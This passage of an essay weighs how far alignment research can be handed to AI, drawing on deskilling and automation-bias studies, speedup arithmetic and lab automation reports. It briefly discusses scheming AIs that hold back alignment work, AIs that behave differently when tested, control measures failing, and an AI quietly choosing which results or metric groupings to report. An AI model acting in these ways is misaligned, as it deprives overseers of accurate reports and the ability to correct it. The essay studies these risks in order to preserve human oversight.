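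A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, which is not a significant difference. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after they stopped, which is not significantly different from their starting rate. A small retrospective study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later.

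Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If they are right, the Polish result is more relevant than the Norwegian one to a team that delegates research, because that team will keep using AI.

Learning to use an unfamiliar tool is closer to research than spotting polyps, which is a visual skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 52 programmers did two tasks that required a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect of 0.74 standard deviations, and had not finished the tasks significantly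 faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
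| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how they worked, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the highest scores let the AI write their code. The main difference between them and the people who delegated everything was what they did next, which took less than five extra minutes.

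In another experiment, which used logic puzzles, people used AI more when it was cheaper, and those who asked for its help did worse after it was removed (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026). Again, weaker players may have been more likely to ask, which could explain the result.

### Experts who give up a right answer

People can also accept an answer they know enough to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

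In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. The AI's help raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 cases, however, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. But the result suggests a risk for research, where nearly every AI answer comes with citations, plots or code that appear to support it.

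Other experiments found effects of very different sizes:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts made 560 estimates with AI advice. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. That is about 7% of all estimates. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it made them larger.
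- *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment with 27 radiologists. The most experienced were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because good advice probably raised the first figure above what they would have achieved alone.
- In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review adds that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

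Doctors don't always defer to AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who hadn't. They take this as evidence that the physicians didn't simply copy the assessment. But the trial compared ordinary consultations, so it doesn't show what physicians would do with a persuasive wrong answer.

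None of these studies tested alignment researchers, who might be more suspicious of AI than most doctors. But the medical questions had known answers and took minutes to consider. An alignment researcher may have to judge a result that would take weeks to reproduce, which is when people defer most.

### How narrow answers steer a design

An AI can influence a design even if every answer it gives is correct, because it also decides what to leave out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent without formal authority chooses which findings to report. Suppose an AI tries 150 designs for a monitor and presents the five it considers best. The team picks one, but the AI has narrowed the field by a factor of 30 and the team by a factor of five. The team might have accepted slightly lower accuracy for a design it could understand, but if the AI prefers designs with high scores, the team may never see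 that one.

The choices an AI makes by default are harder to notice. Suppose a team asks an AI how five learning-rate schedules affect honesty, measured as the gap between the probabilities a model states and how often it is right. To calculate this gap, the AI has to decide how to group the answers. If a model gives 100 answers with a stated probability of 60% and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with a stated probability of 80% and gets 60 right, the gap is 20 percentage points in each group. If the AI instead puts all 200 answers together, the average stated probability is 70%, the model is right 70% of the time, and the gap is zero. Both calculations fit the team's description of the measure, and the AI could pick either one without telling the team.

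In a reply to Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, one researcher argued that every long crisp task involves fuzzy choices. An AI that writes a new code base makes dozens of them, such as how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns to point out. Checking them all would take too long, and they are spread throughout the work, which makes them hard to inspect separately. Leike answered that most of these choices probably don't matter much, and that for some time people will still evaluate the important results. He may well be right about most of them, but the choice of how to group the answers determines whether the model looks honest, and someone has to know enough about the measure to realize that this choice matters.

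The AI also influences what people ask next. If it calls one schedule promising and another a dead end in its summary, the team will probably follow up the first. In work by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent ruled out signals from inside a model after a few small experiments, and a team that believed it would have abandoned a whole line of research. Anthropic found that human starting ideas didn't improve its agents' results, which gives teams another reason to leave such choices to AI.

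The researcher who replied to Leike expects this influence to grow. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week may develop a sense of what is worth pursuing that nobody can put into words. People would then have to follow its judgement or give up much of its productivity.

### Calculators, compilers and partial delegation

People have handed over mental work to machines before without losing control of the result. Accounting software took over the arithmetic, as Shen and Tamkin point out, and accountants moved on to finding better ways to keep books and plan taxes. Most programmers never read the processor instructions a compiler produces from their code. In the model, their $E$ for those instructions is close to zero, but they still decide what the program is for.

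Relying on a good compiler works because it does what the program specifies, so $\alpha$ is close to 1. Its remaining choices, such as which processor register holds a number, also rarely matter to the programmer. Relying on the unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis is similar, since people wrote the statement and can check the proof without following it. An AI that decides how to measure honesty has much more influence over the design. Aghion and Tirole likewise find that a principal should be more willing to delegate decisions that matter little to her, or on which she can trust the agent, and should keep decisions she already understands very well.

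Herrmann and colleagues make a more general case for partial delegation. They prove that someone willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent must consider its beliefs and values almost perfectly aligned with her own. For a limited set of decisions, she can rationally delegate to a considerably misaligned agent if it is accurate enough. For example, people hire financial advisers for their expertise even though they would rather not pay the fees.

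One of their examples also shows why it helps to understand an answer. Suppose an overly cautious forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it is going to rain and a 40% chance whenever it isn't. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely can pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If she lets the forecaster decide, it never buys, because even a 60% chance of a dollar is worth only 60 cents. If she asks for the forecast instead, and knows that 60% means it will rain, she buys whenever the forecast is 60% and makes 10 cents half the time, or 5 cents on average. She does better by delegating the forecast and keeping the decision, but only because she knows something about the forecaster that isn't in its answer.

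People can delegate bounded subproblems to AI and keep real authority, as long as they still know enough to find errors in its answers. Moving to higher-level work doesn't guarantee that they will keep this authority. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because compilers rarely make mistakes, but Shen and Tamkin argue that people who supervise AI-written code still need the skill to find its errors.

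### Ways to keep people informed

An easy precaution is to write down an answer before looking at the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research that found this reduces over-reliance. But it is far from a complete solution. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so we can't tell how many more they would have given up without this precaution.

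Recording a first answer is useful even if it doesn't change anyone's decision, because the team can later count how often its members switched answers and check whether they were right to. For instance, each member could write down which schedule they expect to perform best and what result would surprise them before reading the five numbers from the learning-rate experiment. The method is less useful when people have no basis for a first answer, as with an unfamiliar monitor design.

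Explanations are a less reliable remedy because they can increase over-reliance. However, *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A proof sketch with small steps may therefore help a team more than a fluent account of why a training method works.

For the answers that matter most, someone can derive the result again without seeing how the AI did it. In the learning-rate experiment, a person could calculate the honesty gap from the raw answers. If they grouped the answers differently from the AI and got a different result, they would discover a choice that nobody knew the AI had made. Checking a random sample this way is good for catching common errors but not rare ones. If a team rederives 5% of the answers and ten are wrong, it has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 5%.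 It makes sense to rederive every answer that would change the design if it were wrong, and to sample from the rest.

A team can also make better use of its right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal who knows nothing about the projects may still be able to get the agent to disclose which ones would harm her, by withholding approval until he does. This works only if she can easily verify what he discloses. For the monitor, the team could refuse any design that comes without the scores of all 150 candidates and examples of answers that the chosen one gets wrong. It would be wise to announce this rule in advance, since Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives.

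The evidence for rotating people through periods of work without AI is weaker than it might seem. The Polish clinics already had a kind of rotation, because doctors worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) after it was introduced. If AI caused the drop in detection, working without it nearly half the time didn't prevent the drop. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills when they stopped using AI altogether, so longer periods without it might work better than alternate days, but neither study tested this. Asking the AI questions about its work might preserve more understanding with less effort, judging by the programmers who did so.

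A team needs some way to measure what its members still understand. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but learn very different amounts. Its results suggest that testing people without AI helps to tell them apart. A research team could run such a test every few months by picking 20 recently adopted answers and asking the people who approved them to explain, without AI, why each is right and what it assumes. If they can explain only four, $E$ is probably around 0.2.

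## The cost in speed, and the pressure to automate everything

Everything people do to keep authority over a design takes time, from writing acceptance tests to rederiving the AI's answers. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the cost. Suppose people must do a fraction $h$ of a project, measured by how long each part would take without AI, and the rest becomes $s$ times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

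$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}.$$

This can never exceed $1/h$, however fast the AI is:

| Share people do ($h$) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The better AI gets, the more speed a team gives up by keeping people involved. If people do 10% of the work and the AI is 10 times faster than they are, the work goes about half as fast as it would if the AI did all of it. If the AI is 100 times faster, the work goes less than a tenth as fast.

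The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. If they can work at the same time, a team with $h=10\%$ and an AI 10 times faster could finish 10 times sooner instead of 5.3. Carlsmith suggests something like this in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, with automated research continuing while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. But by the time they find one, the AI may have built a month of further work on the mistake.

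Teams can also speed up the human work. If AI tools halve the time people need for each judgement, the upper limit on speedup doubles, just as it would if the team dropped half of the human work. Sometimes other parts of a project limit its speed more than people do. Suppose training runs that nobody can speed up take 20% of a project's time, and human work takes another 1%. The project can then go at most about 4.8 times faster, and removing the people raises that limit only to 5.

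### How much the laboratories have automated

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is taking over some components. A change counts toward the 88% whether a person spent a minute or a day on it, so the figure isn't a value for $h$.

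Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term usually means that AI builds its own successors, but in the article it also covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug them. In that broader sense, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, though they still differ in emphasis.

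Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is only part of research, so this needn't mean eight times the progress. In September the company disclosed that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, up from none in February, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (ABC News, 2026). Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising. About 90% of the work, presumably including that 26%, involves collaboration, in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering in August.

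If the 26% were a share of research time and Claude did that work instantly, research would become 1.35 times faster, before counting any time Claude saves on the rest. So even if the share of work that AI leads rises quickly, the overall pace can still depend mostly on the work people direct.

*AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) describes two disclosures made in the same week, one of them by OpenAI. OpenAI's goals are unusually specific. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that, as of August, no company had achieved full recursive self-improvement and people still chose the research goals.

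These figures support two readings, both described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop. Some experts think full automation is coming, while others see AI as a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already use. Events since then favour the first group on speed. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude's success rate on open-ended coding problems rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. But at that rate, an AI working on ten such problems in a row, with nobody checking in between, would solve all ten only about 6% of the time. The training techniques that models invented for Owen and Bye also fell far short of a human one. Anthropic itself considers it most likely that AI will keep accelerating engineering while people keep control of model research and development.

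Companies also have financial reasons to want more automation than this. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the industry's spending on data centres as essentially a bet on recursive self-improvement, according to Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026), and AI revenue doesn't yet cover that spending. A company that has made this bet will tend to see each human step as delaying its return.

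### The case for handing over more

Carlsmith worries most that people will automate research on AI capabilities but not on safety. Better AI then speeds up the development of still better AI, while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Carlsmith calls this "a recipe for disaster" unless safety turns out to need little work or developers hold capabilities back.

The two kinds of research may well have different values of $h$, because capability research more often has a clear numerical target. Suppose alignment needs five years of work at the human pace, and AI does its share 100 times faster. If people do half the work, it takes two and a half years. If they do 10%, it takes six and a half months, and if they do 1%, five weeks. In those six and a half months, fully automated capability research at the same speed would do more than 50 years of work, though a shortage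 of computing power would probably slow it well before it got that far.

Carlsmith therefore wants developers to aim for what Jan Leike in 2022 called a minimum viable product for alignment, meaning AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence on their own could also build automated researchers and use them to get there sooner. If people couldn't build it on their own, the automated researchers might make it possible.

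People can stay involved in such a system. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "hand-off", in which people no longer do anything meaningful to make the research safe or good. Even AIs much better at research than people could still work under human supervision. How much supervision to keep would depend on how much safety it adds and how much it slows the research.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes further and considers handing over nearly everything, including strategic decisions and the development of successors. It argues that refusing to defer will become less competitive as AI improves, and that methods for controlling untrustworthy AI will eventually stop working. If developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, the essay says they should probably defer, but only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability the work requires. More capable systems are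 more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and even AIs no cleverer than top human experts might run over 30 times faster than people. If people still did 10% of the work, a 30-fold speed advantage would shrink to less than eightfold.

The first AIs in charge wouldn't need to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes for a "basin of good deference", in which AIs that are aligned and wise enough make their successors more aligned and wiser. Given a good start, it tentatively estimates a better than 90% chance that such AIs could manage the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other dangers.

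Much depends on the good start. The essay mostly assumes that someone has already prevented scheming and dealt with anything else that would make behavioural tests misleading, such as AIs that act differently when they know people are testing them. The basin also may not exist. If it doesn't, people could defer to AIs on many tasks, but not on making later AIs trustworthy enough to defer to. A small flaw in the first generation might then get worse with each successor, and by then people would have given up the means to correct it.

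### The case for holding back

The alignment questions that take people longest are often those where nobody can tell whether an AI has done well. People can only think about a question that no experiment or proof can settle. Carlsmith points out that philosophy and futurism work this way and have a poor record of reaching agreement. AI assistance may not help enough. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that it could let ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research.

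When human judgement is slow and unreliable, replacing it with a faster AI judge trained to agree with it saves time without making the answers better. AI agents learn much of their judgement from people, and undetected errors in their research can accumulate. If people keep the decision, they can at least delay it until they have a better method.

The speedup may also be smaller than it appears, for two reasons that removing people from the process would not fix. A scheming AI could hold back good alignment research while working hard on capabilities, which would make $s$ much smaller for the work that matters most. Even with an honest AI, a company might put too little of its computing power and staff into alignment for the automation to help.

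Slowing capability research would give human-paced design a chance to keep up. Redwood Research says that deferring to AI in a rush is hugely risky and that more time is highly preferable. Carlsmith calls restraint on capabilities extremely important, but worries that long worldwide pauses will be hard to achieve. Their disagreement with people who want to hold back is therefore largely about how much time is politically realistic.

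Automation also makes extra time more valuable. If AI works 100 times faster than people, a one-month delay allows about two months' worth of work when people do half of it, and about nine months' worth when they do 10%. A team that has already delegated its lemmas and experiments therefore gains much more from a short delay than one that does everything by hand.

### Proposals to buy time

Support for slowing down grew quickly in autumn 2026. Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed the idea in September, according to ABC News, although other technology leaders and President Trump opposed it. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, writes in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the leading Western laboratories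 issued a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A laboratory could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits suit slow human work better than a fixed-length pause, which ends whether or not the work is ready. If people take eight months instead of three to assess the safeguards, the limit stays in place for the extra five. But whoever assesses the safeguards would face great pressure to decide quickly.

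A limit also needs a measure, and the proposal suggests perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word. A lower number means better prediction. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

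If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit might delay capability work very little. A laboratory could stop improving its models' predictions and use reinforcement learning to make them better at research, so that work would keep accelerating without crossing the limit. A more direct measure for this purpose would be how much AI speeds up AI research, but companies have no agreed way to measure that either. In September, Anthropic urged other developers to publish comparable figures using a public method.

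The podcaster Nathan Labenz suggested a different limit, on how many steps of hidden computation a model may perform for each word or word fragment it writes. This would slow some capability gains and could keep more of the model's reasoning where people can read it. Reviewers would therefore have more time and need less of it, provided that the written reasoning still reflects the model's actual reasoning.

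### Which human steps are worth the delay

A check by a person is worth its delay if it saves more time than it takes. Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of work has a serious error that automatic checks have missed, $c$ the chance that the person catches it, and $L$ the time lost if nobody does. A check that takes time $d$ is worthwhile, on average, if

$$p\,c\,L>d.$$

Suppose a human reviewer catches half of the errors in the work they check. If reading a routine code change takes an hour, and 2% of changes have an error that would take eight hours to repair, the check saves only about five minutes on average and isn't worth doing. Now suppose that checking the formal statement of a lemma takes two days, that 10% of statements are wrong, and that a wrong one wastes 60 days. This check saves three days on average, so it is worth doing. Finally, suppose that a decision to deploy a new system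 takes two weeks to review and has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong. The review is worth doing if the mistake would be worse than losing about eight years, as an irreversible catastrophe would be.

| Human step | Worth its delay? | Evidence that would justify dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a formal proof line by line | Rarely, if the team needs only the result | Independent proof checkers already provide it |
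| Suggesting starting ideas for a search | Probably not, for failures with good benchmarks | Searches that do as well without them, as in Anthropic's experiments |
| Reviewing every code change | Mainly for code that scores or monitors other work | A blind trial in which AI catches the errors people catch |
| Writing the formal statement, metric or protocol | Yes | AI-written tests that outside experts repeatedly fail to game or find irrelevant |
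| Inspecting the method that won | Yes | Planted shortcuts that AI reviewers reliably expose, including unfamiliar kinds |
| Making the overall safety assessment | Yes | Accurate forecasts of later results on new kinds of failure, which outsiders have checked |
| Setting the goal and deciding to deploy | Yes | Test results alone can't settle who should decide |

People can recover much of the speed by dropping only the routine steps. Imagine a project that would take 250 working days without AI. People spend five days writing the tests, five inspecting the winning method and ten deciding what the result means. They do 8% of the work, so the project can become at most 12.5 times faster. If they also spend 50 days reading routine code changes, their share rises to 28% and the limit falls to 3.6 times.

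Code review shows how easy it is to misread the evidence for dropping a human step. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so adding the reviewer would have helped. But to justify replacing people with it, Anthropic would need to know how many bugs it would miss that people now catch.

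Before it drops the human check, a team can find this out by having people and AI separately review the same work, with some errors planted in it. If the AI catches all of 300 planted errors, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. To show the same for a miss rate of one in 10,000, the AI would have to catch all of about 30,000 planted errors. Errors in a safety assessment are too varied and too rare for such a test to be practical, which is a good reason to keep the human check on safety assessments for longer than on code.

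Outside review takes time, but it helps where counting doesn't and can find weaknesses that a company's own staff and models share. METR (2026), for example, examined Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines anticipated in the second. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which could make later reviews quicker.

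No track record can justify leaving the choice of goals to AI, because people may disagree about goals even when they agree on every fact. Redwood Research would keep people in control of long-term decisions about values even after handing AI nearly all the research and strategy. For the other steps, a good record justifies dropping the human check only for the kind of model and work it covers. A new model may fail differently, so the team would need to repeat the comparison, which requires people who still know how to do the review.
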